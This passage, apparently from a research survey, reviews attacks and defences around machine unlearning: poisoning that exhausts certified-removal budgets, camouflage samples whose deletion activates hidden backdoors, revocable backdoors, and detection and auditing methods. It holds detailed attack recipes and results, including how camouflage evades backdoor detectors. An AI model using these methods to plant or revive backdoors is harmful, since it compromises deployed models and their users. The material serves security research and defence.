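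Some approximate methods come with a proof that their output is hard to tell from a retrained model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define certified removal by requiring, for every set S of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(updated model is in S) / P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε.

A looser version also allows a small extra probability δ. Bringing the weights close to those of a retrained model is not enough, because even a small difference can reveal that a deleted record was in the data. For example, a linear model might have one weight per customer, which stays at exactly zero if that customer's record was never in the data. If removal leaves the weight at 0.001, anyone who sees it knows that the record was there.

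Guo and colleagues remove data from linear classifiers with an influence-function update. The update usually leaves the model slightly away from the new minimum of the training loss, and the gradient of the loss at that point measures the error. Random noise added to the loss during the original training hides the error as long as the error stays small. The upper bound on the error after T removals is T times the bound for one removal.

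The provider therefore keeps a running total, β, of the largest error the updates could have caused, and retrains when it exceeds

β_trigger = σε / √(2 · ln(3 / 2δ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the limit is about 0.228. If each removal adds 0.01, the provider can process 22 requests quickly and must retrain on the 23rd. Retraining resets the total to zero.

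Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked this budget. Their attacker makes small changes to some training examples, keeps the labels, and later requests their deletion one by one. The changes make each deletion add as much as possible to β. The table gives the average number of requests the provider could process before having to retrain:

| Data | Ordinary examples | Poisoned examples |
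|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ten classes | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Handwritten digits, 3 or 8 only | 132 | 8.15 |
| Clothing | 119 | 38.9 |
| Human activity, from sensor readings | 42.2 | 8.95 |

At one setting with less noise, every poisoned request forced a retraining. The attacker gained little from knowing the provider's training data, since poison made from similar data worked almost as well. The provider could resist the attack by penalising large weights more heavily. For the digits 3 and 8, this raised the interval between retrainings under attack to 512 requests, but accuracy on the unpoisoned data fell from 95.4% to 92.6%.

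This poison wastes computing time and leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so it isn't re-poisoning. It could still matter indirectly, because a provider facing constant retraining might switch to a faster method that doesn't guarantee removal of the deleted data's influence.

### Certificates for long sequences

Later work tries to stop the error from growing with the number of requests. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, check the remaining slope after each deletion and keep correcting until it is small enough, so each round begins with a limited error. They prove how many corrections (Newton steps) are enough, with high probability, even when people eventually delete a fixed share of the whole dataset:

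| What the provider keeps between requests | To certify each release separately | To certify the whole sequence of releases |
|---|---|---|
| A private model without noise | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Only the published, noisy model | 2 steps | 3 steps |

Certifying the whole sequence is harder because someone can compare the releases. If the corrections are equally accurate, T releases need √T times as much noise as one, so 100 releases need ten times as much. An extra step makes each correction accurate enough to avoid this increase. Starting from the published model also requires another step, because that model's noise enters the next update.

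In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) change the standard that an unlearned model is compared with. After the fifth deletion, the usual standard is a model retrained without any of the five deleted groups. They use the model that would have resulted from the same first four deletions if the fifth group had never been in the data. This keeps the computation per request fixed. On handwritten digits from 2,480 writers, 51 training steps per request gave 87.4% accuracy over 100 deletions, compared with 88.3% for full retraining, which took 200 steps.

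The change is legitimate only when requests are independent, and requests to delete poison often are not. Benarroch and colleagues tested this with 16 identical copies of one mislabelled image, which resemble a small batch of poison. They scored how well an attacker could tell whether the copies had ever been in the training data, and the certificate allowed a score of at most 0.30. The attacker scored 0.15 when the provider deleted all 16 copies in one request, but 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91 when the provider split them into two, four and eight separately certified requests. Each request had a valid-looking certificate, but with eight requests the attacker's score was about three times the limit.

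A provider that finds some of an attacker's images this month and more next month would split them in the same way. The test detects traces rather than harmful behaviour, and an ordinary writer's images stayed within the limit however the provider split them. Still, the result is a good reason to certify related deletions of poison together. Both this proof and that of Shang, Zou and colleagues assume a loss with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have.

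### What equivalence to retraining promises

The definition of certified removal covers every set of models, so S can be the set of models with a working backdoor, say those with an attack success rate above 50%. With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, any probability can grow by a factor of at most 1.65. If the provider has found all the poison and only 1% of retrained models would be in S, the certified model has at most a 1.65% chance of being in S. This safety guarantee covers even remnants in the weights that a test might miss.

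Now suppose that enough poison remains, or that the attacker has withdrawn the camouflage, so that 95% of retrained models would have the backdoor. The other 5% would be free of it, and the certified model's chance of being free of it is at most 1.65 times that, or about 8%. The same certificate therefore guarantees at least about a 92% chance that the backdoor works. A method that removed the backdoor anyway, as Potion tries to do, would violate the certificate.

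## Do more rounds of deletion strengthen or weaken a backdoor?

More rounds of deletion can either raise or lower a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR), depending mostly on which samples are deleted. The number of rounds hardly matters under full retraining, but approximate updates can make ASR jump up and down from round to round. Nearly all of this evidence comes from requests that an attacker chose, so it is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary users' requests.

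### Deleting camouflage one batch at a time

*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* has the most detailed record of ASR over a series of requests. In its attack, BAU, the trigger is a white square in the corner of the image, and the mitigation images act as camouflage. The attacker requests deletion of the mitigation images in ten equal batches, and the provider retrains from scratch after each one. The ASR figures are averages over five runs:

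| Mitigation images deleted | Handwritten digits | Clothing | German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 12.7% | 2.6% | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 22.1% | 5.2% |
| 70% | 37.5% | 14.9% | 29.8% | 20.3% |
| 90% | 81.3% | 44.5% | 58.9% | 57.9% |
| 100% | 93.9% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% |

The first five batches raised ASR by about 10 points on average, and the last five raised it by 72. Later batches had more effect because each removed a larger share of the remaining mitigation images. The digit dataset started with 50 poisoned images and 150 mitigation images, so the first batch of 15 lowered the ratio of mitigation to poisoned images from 3 to 2.7, while the ninth, also of 15, halved it from 0.6 to 0.3.

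How well camouflage works depends on more than the number of images. On CIFAR-10, 100 mitigation images almost completely hid the effect of 300 poisoned ones, although the toy model of camouflage would give the attacker's label a probability of 75%. The square was stronger in the mitigation images, which probably gave each one more influence than a poisoned image.

Each network is retrained from scratch, so the ten rounds do not build on one another. A provider that saved up all the requests and retrained once would get the same result, apart from chance variation. ASR rises because the mix of training data changes, and the rounds only let the attacker make that change gradually.

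Under SISA, the attacker needs more images because each shard's network trains on only part of the poison. With nine shards, the attacker needed 400 poisoned and 1,100 mitigation images of digits, or about 44 and 122 per shard. That is close to the 50 and 150 needed for a single network, so the number of images needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of shards. The paper's introduction calls this growth exponential, which its results don't support. Nine shards also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 78%. Dividing the data into slices made much less difference.

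### Camouflage under approximate unlearning

In *UBA-Inf*, Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024) designed camouflage that also works when the provider adjusts existing weights. The attacker uses influence functions to estimate how small changes to a camouflage image would affect a network's loss on the poisoned images, then alters each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 255 in the direction that raises that loss. The attacker does this on a substitute network, using a similar dataset a tenth the size of the training set, and needs no access to the provider's weights.

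In the paper's best-known example, the attacker plants 400 backdoor samples and 200 camouflage samples in CIFAR-10. The attack success rate (ASR) is 21.9% while the camouflage is in place and 100% after the provider deletes it and retrains. Clean accuracy stays at about 93%. The paper's text gives the number 400, but its tables list 600 backdoor samples for the same results. With 400, ASR before the deletion was 17.8%.

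They tested two approximate methods as well as retraining. PUMA estimates the influence of the deleted samples and corrects the weights for it. GBU (gradient-based unlearning) changes the weights as if a perturbed copy had replaced each deleted sample. These are the attack success rates for a small patch trigger:

| Dataset | Before deletion | After full retraining | After PUMA | After GBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
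| CIFAR-10 | 21.9% | 100.0% | 80.4% | 83.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 29.4% | 100.0% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| German traffic signs | 22.2% | 99.9% | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.6% | 92.3% | 71.7% | 64.3% |

With SISA and five shards, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 rose from 17.0% to 99.9%. Exact methods activated the backdoor more fully than approximate methods did. The approximate methods also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three or four points. Some triggers failed, including one that kept the poisoned images' labels correct and reached an ASR of only 5% on traffic signs after retraining.

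Under full retraining, ASR again rose slowly and then quickly. On CIFAR-10 it was 33% after the attacker had deleted half the camouflage, 52% after 70% and 87% after 90%. The approximate methods behaved differently when Huang and colleagues split the 200 camouflage images into four requests of 50:

| Camouflage images deleted so far | ASR with GBU | ASR with PUMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
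| 50 | 51.5% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 17.2% | 41.4% |
| 150 | 24.4% | 82.2% |
| 200 | 77.0% | 76.7% |

With GBU, ASR more than doubled after the first request, fell below its starting level after the second and tripled after the fourth. Huang and colleagues do not explain the fall or say how much the figures vary between runs, so the fall may be partly noise. But a provider who tested the right trigger after the second request would have concluded that the deletions were making the model safer. In both sequences, ASR ended a few points lower than when all 200 images were deleted at once, so splitting the request did not strengthen the backdoor.

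Other people's deletions can also interfere with the attack. Huang and colleagues mixed the 200 camouflage images with randomly chosen clean images and deleted them all in a single update. With GBU, ASR after the update was 53.5% when the batch contained 1,800 clean images and 19.7% when it contained 4,800. PUMA was much less sensitive, and its ASR was still 67.1% with 4,800 clean images. At that batch size, clean accuracy had fallen to about 85% with both methods. The clean deletions may have outweighed the attacker's contribution to the GBU update, or the general damage to the model may have weakened the backdoor too.

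### Backdoors that fade

Many services keep training their models on new data, and a backdoor can fade during this training without any deletion. Huang and colleagues trained a network on a series of tasks, each containing a random 30% of the CIFAR-10 training set. After 200 epochs of clean training, an attacker added 400 backdoor samples over the next 40 epochs, and all later data was clean. The attack success rate (ASR) dropped below 50% within about 20 epochs of the last poisoned data.

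This is usually called catastrophic forgetting. The new images contain no trigger, so nothing reinforces the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, while training keeps moving the weights that the link depends on. Clean training evidently changed those weights here, unlike in the linear regression by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

Deleting camouflage samples let the attacker revive a weakened backdoor. In another run, the attacker added 200 camouflage samples during the first 20 of the 40 poisoned epochs. ASR later fell to about 50%, as before, but rose to a new peak when the attacker had the camouflage deleted at epoch 260. It stayed around 70% to 80% for a time and took about 80 epochs to fall below 50% again, four times as long as the ordinary backdoor had lasted. This happened with both GBU and LIRF, a method for continually trained models that fine-tunes on the deleted samples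 with random labels. Results were similar for rotated images of handwritten digits, with the deletion at epoch 280.

Timing matters because the deletion adds to whatever remains of the backdoor. In the toy model of the traffic-sign network, the trigger's weight w must exceed 4 for the network to read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. Suppose w is 5 when the poisoned data stops arriving, each epoch of clean training shrinks it by 1%, and deleting the camouflage adds 2:

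| Epoch of the deletion | w just before | w just after | Epochs until w falls below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 56 |
| 22 | 4.01 | 6.01 | 41 |
| 60 | 2.74 | 4.74 | 17 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 3.83 | 0 |

An early deletion produces the strongest backdoor and keeps it usable for the longest time after activation. A later deletion produces a weaker backdoor, but one that is usable at a later date. The backdoor works until epoch 56 if the deletion happens at epoch 0, and until epoch 77 if it happens at epoch 60. By epoch 100, too little of the backdoor remains for a deletion to revive it. A real deletion would not strengthen the backdoor by the same amount every time, but the pattern fits Huang and colleagues' observation that earlier deletion gives a higher ASR. Their attacker can query the model and send the deletion request when ASR is about to drop too low.

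The fourfold figure compares an attacker who intervenes again with one who does not. Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker who simply adds more poison at epoch 260, which might work as well. They also did not delete 200 clean images at that point to check whether the camouflage mattered.

Clean training before a deletion gives limited protection. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the camouflaged CIFAR-10 network on clean data, ASR fell from 21.9% to 8.2%, but deleting the camouflage with GBU still raised it to 81.0%. Fine-tuning after the deletion worked far better against the patch trigger, reducing ASR to about 10%. It was less effective against Narcissus, an optimised trigger, which kept an ASR of 54% after GBU and 90% after full retraining.

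Whether a backdoor fades also depends on poisoned data staying out of later training, so a provider that retrains on all its accumulated data may restore one that had already faded.

### Steering a model over many requests

An attacker who can respond to the model's current state may use a long series of updates more efficiently. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, studied an attacker who owns none of the training data but can tamper with other people's requests to add, delete or modify records as those requests arrive. The attacker can slightly alter new data, or turn a deletion into a modification so that an altered record stays in the training set. The attacker cannot go back to a request once it has passed.

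The attacker learns a policy by reinforcement learning. Given the current weights θₜ and the next request, the policy decides whether to tamper and how. It aims to minimise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ · (distance from θₜ₊₁ to θ_target) + (number of requests altered),

where θ_target is a set of weights the attacker wants the model to reach, and γ sets how much later rounds count. The second term discourages unnecessary tampering, which could expose the attacker.

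Zhao, Qian and colleagues ran sequences of 300 requests with a first-order unlearning method, which corrects the model using gradients. They used synthetic data, census records and images of the digits 1 and 7. Tampering with every request brought the model steadily closer to the target. The learned policy got nearly as close while altering fewer requests, and random tampering achieved little.

This shows that small changes can accumulate in a direction the attacker chooses. It does not show that a backdoor grows stronger, because the experiment measured the distance between weights, and two models with similar weights can respond differently to a trigger. The target weights also came from an attack on particular test inputs, which did not need a trigger. In the comparison without an attack, 300 unaltered requests did not move the model towards the target. This is some evidence against accidental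 drift towards one arbitrary set of weights, but the training data held no poison that those requests could have revived.

*Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, a 2025 conference submission, describes an attacker who sends two, three or five deletion requests, each with a different goal. The attacker plants several groups of samples in advance, so that deleting each group pushes the weights in a known direction. In two dimensions, an attacker with three groups that push at 120° to one another could move the weights in any direction by deleting suitable amounts of one or two groups. The attacker can therefore choose a goal after training, without planting new poison for each request.

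After a single deletion request on CIFAR-100, this attack's success rate rose from 0% to between 88% and 92%, depending on the unlearning method. For a series of requests, the main results are running times, which do not show whether the first attack still works after the second. It might not, because the second request changes the weights that the first one set.

### Deletions that switch a backdoor off

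In the camouflage attacks, the attacker keeps the poison and deletes what suppresses it. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an attacker who uses a backdoor and then has some of the poisoned images deleted to hide the evidence. The attacker trains a trigger generator on a simulation of both steps, rewarding triggers that work before the deletion and fail after it.

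On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data, or about 2,500 images, without changing any labels. The provider later deleted 250 of them in one request. Song and colleagues used a first-order method and UnrollSGD, which works through several training steps on the deleted images. They also tested four existing backdoors that nobody had designed to be removable:

| Backdoor | ASR before deletion | ASR after first-order unlearning | ASR after UnrollSGD |
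|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 29.8% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| WaNet | 65.3% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Sleeper Agent | 90.3% | 57.5% | 18.6% |
| COMBAT | 98.5% | 46.0% | 17.6% |
| Revocable, designed for the first-order method | 98.4% | 25.1% | 4.4% |
| Revocable, designed for UnrollSGD | 97.3% | 12.9% | 0.1% |

Deleting a tenth of the poison weakened every backdoor, whereas an attacker who deletes camouflage samples strengthens the backdoor. The effect therefore depends on whether the deleted samples were supporting the backdoor or suppressing it.

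Unlearning may have lowered ASR partly by making the network less likely to predict the attacker's target class for any image, since the deleted images all belonged to that class. With UnrollSGD, clean accuracy for the revocable backdoors fell by about 11 points, roughly what one would expect if the network never predicted one of its ten classes. This cannot explain the whole fall in ASR, since WaNet's ASR fell by 59 points while clean accuracy fell by less than one. Deleting 250 clean images of the same class would have been a useful control.

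The backdoor may also be easy to reactivate. About 2,250 poisoned images, or 4.5% of the training set, remained after the deletion, and in a separate test, poisoning only 3% of the data gave an ASR of 90%. If the provider later retrained from scratch, the backdoor would presumably return at close to full strength. Song and colleagues did not test retraining or a second request, but their results suggest that the same deletion could disable a backdoor under an approximate method and leave it working under an exact one.

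### Comparing the studies

The results for Huang and colleagues and Song and colleagues are for CIFAR-10.

| Study | Who chose the requests | Rounds | Unlearning method | ASR at start | ASR at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, four datasets | Attacker, deleting camouflage | 10 | Full retraining | 0.5–5.1% | 78–94% |
| The same, attacking a single image | Attacker, deleting camouflage | 1 | SISA | 0% | 100% |
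| Huang and colleagues | Attacker, deleting camouflage | 1 | Full retraining | 21.9% | 100% |
| The same | Attacker, deleting camouflage | 4 | GBU | 21.9% | 77.0% |
| The same | Attacker, deleting camouflage | 4 | PUMA | 21.9% | 76.7% |
| The same, with continued training | Attacker, deleting camouflage | 1 | GBU or LIRF | About 50% | 70–80%, then below 50% after 80 epochs |
| Zhao, Qian and colleagues | Other users, with tampering by the attacker | 300 | First-order | Not measured | Not measured |
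| *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* | Attacker, with a new goal each time | 2, 3 or 5 | Five methods | Main results give running time | Main results give running time |
| Song and colleagues | Attacker, deleting poison | 1 | First-order | 98.4% | 25.1% |
| The same | Attacker, deleting poison | 1 | UnrollSGD | 97.3% | 0.1% |

The study with the longest sequence of deletion rounds did not measure attack success rate (ASR). The longest sequence with ASR measurements used full retraining, in which no round can affect the next. Only Huang and colleagues measured a backdoor after each of several approximate unlearning updates, in two four-round sequences where the attacker made every request.

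### What ordinary requests might do

A brief search found no study that tracks ASR over a long run of ordinary deletion requests. The closest evidence comes from controls in single-request attacks. In one control, Arazzi and colleagues used a random trigger and randomly chosen poisoned images, so the backdoor worked from the start. When the provider then deleted clean images from another class, ASR fell from 89.5% to 84.6% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 75.6% to 80.0% on STL-10. In Liu and colleagues' attack, random deletions lowered ASR from 37.4% to 26.7%. Deleting clean data once therefore seems to modestly strengthen or weaken a working backdoor.

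Repeated deletion requests could raise the poisoned share of the training data if other people withdraw clean images and the attacker withdraws nothing. If 500 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, poison makes up 5% of the data at first and 10% after other people have withdrawn 5,000 images. Song and colleagues found that ASR rose from 72% to 98% as the poisoned share went from 1% to 5%, though they changed the amount of poison and not the amount of clean data. A provider that retrained faithfully after every request might therefore strengthen a backdoor slightly each time. The effect would be slow, because users would have to withdraw half of the dataset to double the poison's share.

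Measuring the effect of ordinary requests would require an experiment with several starting points, because a rise in ASR can have different causes:

| Starting network | What a later rise in ASR would suggest |
|---|---|
| Never poisoned | General damage makes the network choose the attacker's label more often |
| All poison deleted in round 1 | A later update revived something left in the weights |
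| 100 of 500 poisoned images deleted in round 1 | Updates re-taught the trigger from the other 400 |
| Working backdoor, with no poison deleted | Ordinary deletions strengthen an existing backdoor |
| Camouflaged backdoor, with no requests from the attacker | Other people's deletions weakened the camouflage |

A ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs would be small enough to repeat the experiment many times. A language model of about a billion parameters, with a trigger made of unusual words, would help test whether the results extend beyond images. The researchers would apply 100 deletion requests to each network and compare full retraining, SISA, gradient ascent with the retain set, fine-tuning, SCRUB and SSD. They would adjust each method's settings beforehand on separate data.

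Another set of networks would receive the same number of training steps on the retain set but no deletions, to separate the effect of deletion from the backdoor's fading under continued training. The researchers would also process the same 100 requests as a single batch. If the batch and the sequence gave different results under an approximate method but not under retraining, the difference would come from applying the updates one after another.

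The order and content of the requests should vary too. Some sequences would delete images at random, and others would delete mostly stop signs or mostly speed-limit signs, the two classes involved in the backdoor. Running each set of requests forwards, backwards and in several random orders would show how much the order affects the backdoor.

After every round, the researchers would measure the attack success rate (ASR) on images from outside the attacker's target class. ASR alone can be misleading, because it also falls when a network stops predicting the target class. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) adds a measure called backdoor accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network labels correctly. If ASR falls and backdoor accuracy rises, the network has learned to ignore the trigger. If both fall, the network may be damaged. Accuracy on each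 class of clean images would help tell these cases apart.

Park and colleagues' unlearning margin, calculated for the attacker's label on triggered images, would give earlier warning than the attack success rate (ASR). The margin could rise from −6 to −1 over 50 rounds without changing any predictions, so ASR would stay at zero. The researchers should also report the highest ASR in each sequence, not only the last.

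Detecting a backdoor that rarely returns would require many independent deletion sequences. If the backdoor returned in none of 20 sequences, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 sequences, the limit would be about 3%. Rounds within a sequence don't count as independent trials, because each round starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

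## Can a provider detect and prevent the return of harmful behaviour?

Nearly every experiment so far assumed that the provider changes its model's weights when somebody requests a deletion. A real provider might only delete the stored record or add a filter that blocks certain answers. The risk in practice therefore depends first on how often providers change the weights in response to deletion requests.

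### What a deletion request reaches

Under European data protection law, people have rights over a model as well as its training data, unless the model is anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024* from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addresses when a model counts as anonymous. CNIL, the French regulator, considers that large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous.

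A provider may not have to change a model's weights in response to a deletion request. According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), a provider can weigh the cost of retraining against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure would cause. For example, if a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model, the provider may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. CNIL also recommends that providers tell people whether they are applying a request to the training data or to the model, since changing the data may not affect a model that has already been trained.

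The law is disputed. In *Models in the dark*, a survey of erasure in machine learning, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) contrast CNIL's position with that of Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that people have a legal basis for demanding full retraining. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* that it is unacceptable to rely on unproven technology such as machine unlearning to fulfil people's rights. Regulators may also order a company to erase a whole dataset or the model itself, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild in *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024).

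An earlier version of the French guidance, CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), gives some idea of how often a provider might update its weights. It allows periodic retraining that covers several requests at once. The provider must normally respond within a month, but can take two more if the requests are complex or numerous. Meeting those deadlines by retraining would take four to twelve rounds a year. At one round a month, the 300 successive deletions in Kim and colleagues' test of image generators would take 25 years.

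### Whether the attacks are realistic

The attacks arguably target a service that hardly exists. Ren and colleagues looked for commercial products in 2025 and found none that explicitly offered unlearning. The EDPB's *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025) describes the available erasure techniques as early-stage research. Several of the attacks also need one person to supply a large share of the training data and then choose exactly which records to withdraw.

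However, a camouflage attack doesn't require an unlearning product. It works under full retraining, so the provider only has to delete the camouflage from its stored data and later train a new model on what remains. The current model would be unaffected, but the next version would learn the backdoor with nothing to suppress it. By then, the provider might not connect the backdoor to deletion requests it had processed months earlier.

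A provider that can retrain a small image classifier overnight would find it hard to argue that the cost of retraining is disproportionate. Small classifiers are also easier for one contributor to poison. The sceptic's case is therefore much stronger for large language models than for the kind of model that most of the attack experiments used.

### Screening requests before acting on them

*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, which introduced the BAU attack, found that standard detectors missed the backdoor while the camouflage was in place. Neural Cleanse gave the networks an average anomaly score of 1.06, and only a score above 2 indicates a backdoor. A second detector did slightly worse than random guessing. Such detectors should work once the backdoor is active, but running them after every deletion request takes a lot of computation. Another defence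 is to look for camouflage in the requests themselves.

*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* therefore proposes two cheaper checks, which the provider runs before deleting anything. The first measures how unsure the model is about the image in the request:

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ p_c²,

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. If the traffic-sign network is 99% sure that an ordinary photograph shows a stop sign, the impurity is about 0.02. Camouflage images get higher values because the poisoned images pull the network towards another label. In the toy model with 100 poisoned and 500 camouflage samples, the network gives "stop" a probability of 83% and "speed limit" 17%, so the impurity is 0.28.

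The second check, for SISA, calculates the standard deviation of the probabilities that the shards' networks give to an image's correct label. The network that trained on a camouflage image may give that label 95%, while four others give it 30% to 50%, so the standard deviation is about 0.2. For an ordinary image, the probabilities are mostly similar and the standard deviation is close to zero.

The table shows how well the checks separated camouflage images from clean training images before any deletions, averaged over four datasets. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a check rates a random camouflage image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

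| Check | Attack | One network | Five shards | Nine shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | On a single image | 0.96 | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Uncertainty | White-square trigger | 0.84 | 0.70 | Not tested |
| Disagreement between networks | White-square trigger | Not applicable | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Against the single-image attack on one network, the uncertainty check was perfect in 12 of 20 measurements taken during the deletions. Sharding weakened both checks.

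A score of 0.84 could still mean many false alarms in a real service. If the suspicion scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a provider could catch about three-quarters of the camouflage while wrongly flagging about a quarter of the clean images. Suppose 40 of 1,000 requests come from an attacker. The check would flag about 30 of those and 240 of the other 960, so eight out of nine flagged requests would be innocent. Some of these might be well-founded deletion requests, since a model's predictions are also likely to be uncertain for mislabelled or unusual records. Rejecting flagged requests outright, one of the paper's two suggestions, would therefore be hard to defend. The other suggestion, running a full backdoor detector after the deletion, is safer.

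Clean requests get past this kind of screening. In the Clean Unlearning Attack by Arazzi and colleagues, the attacker has ordinary photographs deleted, and the network may be fully confident about each one. In Liu and colleagues' attack, the harm comes from the combination of deletions, so no single photograph would reveal it. To catch such a request, the provider would have to apply the update to a private copy of the model and examine what changed.

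### Letting the provider build the forget set

For language models, a provider can refuse to train on text that the requester supplies. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, the user gives only a name, such as "Taylor Swift", or a short description, and the provider works out what to delete. A short request is easier to check for authorisation than a long document, which might contain other people's data.

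The method, MAGE, queries the model about the named person many times and counts which events, works and people come up. It keeps the ones that appear in a large enough share of the answers, because a repeated detail is more likely to be memorised than invented. It then queries the model about each of those details and links the results into a graph. The model uses paths through the graph to write questions whose answer is the person to be forgotten, along with questions about related people it should retain knowledge of. The provider uses the first group as the forget set and the second to limit damage to the model's other knowledge.

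On RWKU, which tests whether a model can be made to forget famous people, MAGE with NPO lowered the score for questions about the targets from 0.68 to 0.33. A forget set built from Wikipedia with GPT-4's help lowered it only to 0.64. But with MAGE, the score for related people also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40, and accuracy on general trivia fell from 41% to 17%. Plain gradient ascent did less damage but also removed less of the targeted knowledge.

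This arrangement blocks attacks hidden in the submitted text, such as the optimised strings that Chen and colleagues added to film reviews. It would not stop Li and colleagues' attack, in which the attacker names certain entities to damage the model's knowledge of others. It also doesn't protect against camouflage, because that attack depends on which records the provider removes from the training data. MAGE requires the provider to name the target, so it can't remove a backdoor the provider doesn't know about.

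### Testing after every round

In *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2024), Grimes, Abidi and colleagues called for researchers to test unlearning over repeated rounds. They reason that a provider that complies fully will destroy the original model, so each new round has to start from a model that has already been through unlearning. They found only one earlier paper that tracked accuracy over such a sequence, and it concerned language models.

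In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 went through 40 rounds of unlearning, each deleting 1% of the training images. The Bad Teacher method quickly reduced the network to random guessing, while some other methods kept its accuracy steady or improved it. Accuracy on ordinary images doesn't show whether the network has a backdoor, so a provider would also need to retest the network on the earlier forget sets and every trigger it knows about.

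The cost of doing so grows with the square of the number of rounds. If the provider tests n examples from every forget set so far, round t takes t·n predictions, and T rounds take

n · (1 + 2 + … + T) = n · T(T + 1) / 2.

With 1,000 examples per set, 100 rounds take 5.05 million predictions. An image classifier that handles 1,000 images a second would need 84 minutes, but a language model that takes a second per answer would need 58 days. Testing ten randomly chosen earlier sets each round would keep the number of predictions per round constant, but if harmful behaviour had returned on only one of 100 sets, that round's test would have a 90% chance of missing it.

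Privacy tests can require far more computation. One strong membership inference attack that Grimes and colleagues describe needs over 2.5 million unlearning runs to evaluate a single method. They adapted a weaker version that needs only one run, which is more practical for long sequences of deletion requests.

They also argue for reporting the worst result instead of the average, because a low average is no reassurance to people whose own data is exposed. The same applies to backdoors. If a provider retests 100 known triggers and one has returned to an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% while the rest are at zero, the average is only 0.9%. The highest of 100 noisy measurements will sometimes be high by chance, so the provider should retest any trigger that stands out before acting on the result.

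Retesting a model for personal data is harder than retesting it for poison, because the provider was supposed to delete the data. For a known trigger, the provider can make its own test images and reuse them after every round. To find unknown triggers, it has to search the model, with the computing demands and limits of methods such as Neural Cleanse.

### Giving people evidence of deletion

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that a provider should also be able to show that it has acted on a request. For an answer y to a question x, they compare the original and unlearned models:

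G(x, y) = average over the answer's tokens of [log p_original − log p_unlearned].

If the original model gives each token of a deleted answer a probability of 0.9 and the unlearned one gives it 0.009, the gap G is about 4.6. For a retained answer, G should be near zero. The deletion is auditable if G separates deleted answers from retained ones.

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks. No method met all four of their goals: forgetting the deleted data, keeping the rest, hiding from outsiders which data had been deleted, and leaving a gap between the original and unlearned models that the provider could audit. They therefore add two steps. GapWiden trains the unlearned model further until deleted answers have an average gap of about 6, which makes each token roughly 400 times less likely than before. GapVeil then hides this change from users.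 The original model drafts each reply, and if the gap is too wide, the provider rejects the draft and asks for another without the rejected words. If three further attempts also fail, the provider returns the draft with the smallest gap.

In tests that deleted a tenth of TOFU from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GapVeil raised the average audit score across the eleven methods from 0.94 to nearly 1, and the score for retained knowledge from 0.63 to 0.96. On MUSE's news articles, it raised the audit score from 0.85 to 0.99 but lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.57 to 0.38. The deleted and retained articles had a lot in common, so GapVeil rejected many correct answers.

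A provider could use this measure to watch for forgetting reversal. If the gap for round 1's data shrank from 6 to 2 over the next ten rounds, the deletion would be wearing off even if the model still gave none of the deleted answers. The provider would need to keep both the original model and the old forget set to measure the gap.

The audit would not reveal undiscovered poison. If nobody has deleted the 400 remaining images with yellow squares, the original and unlearned models will both respond to the trigger, so the gap will be close to zero. The audit is also weak evidence of removal, because GapWiden trains the model on the quantity the audit measures. A wide gap shows that the two models treat an answer differently, but the knowledge may still be in the unlearned model's weights. It is certainly still in the original model, which continues to write the replies. The person who requested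 the deletion can't check the result independently either, since Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone with access to the weights might use the gap to extract the deleted data.

### Changing how rounds work

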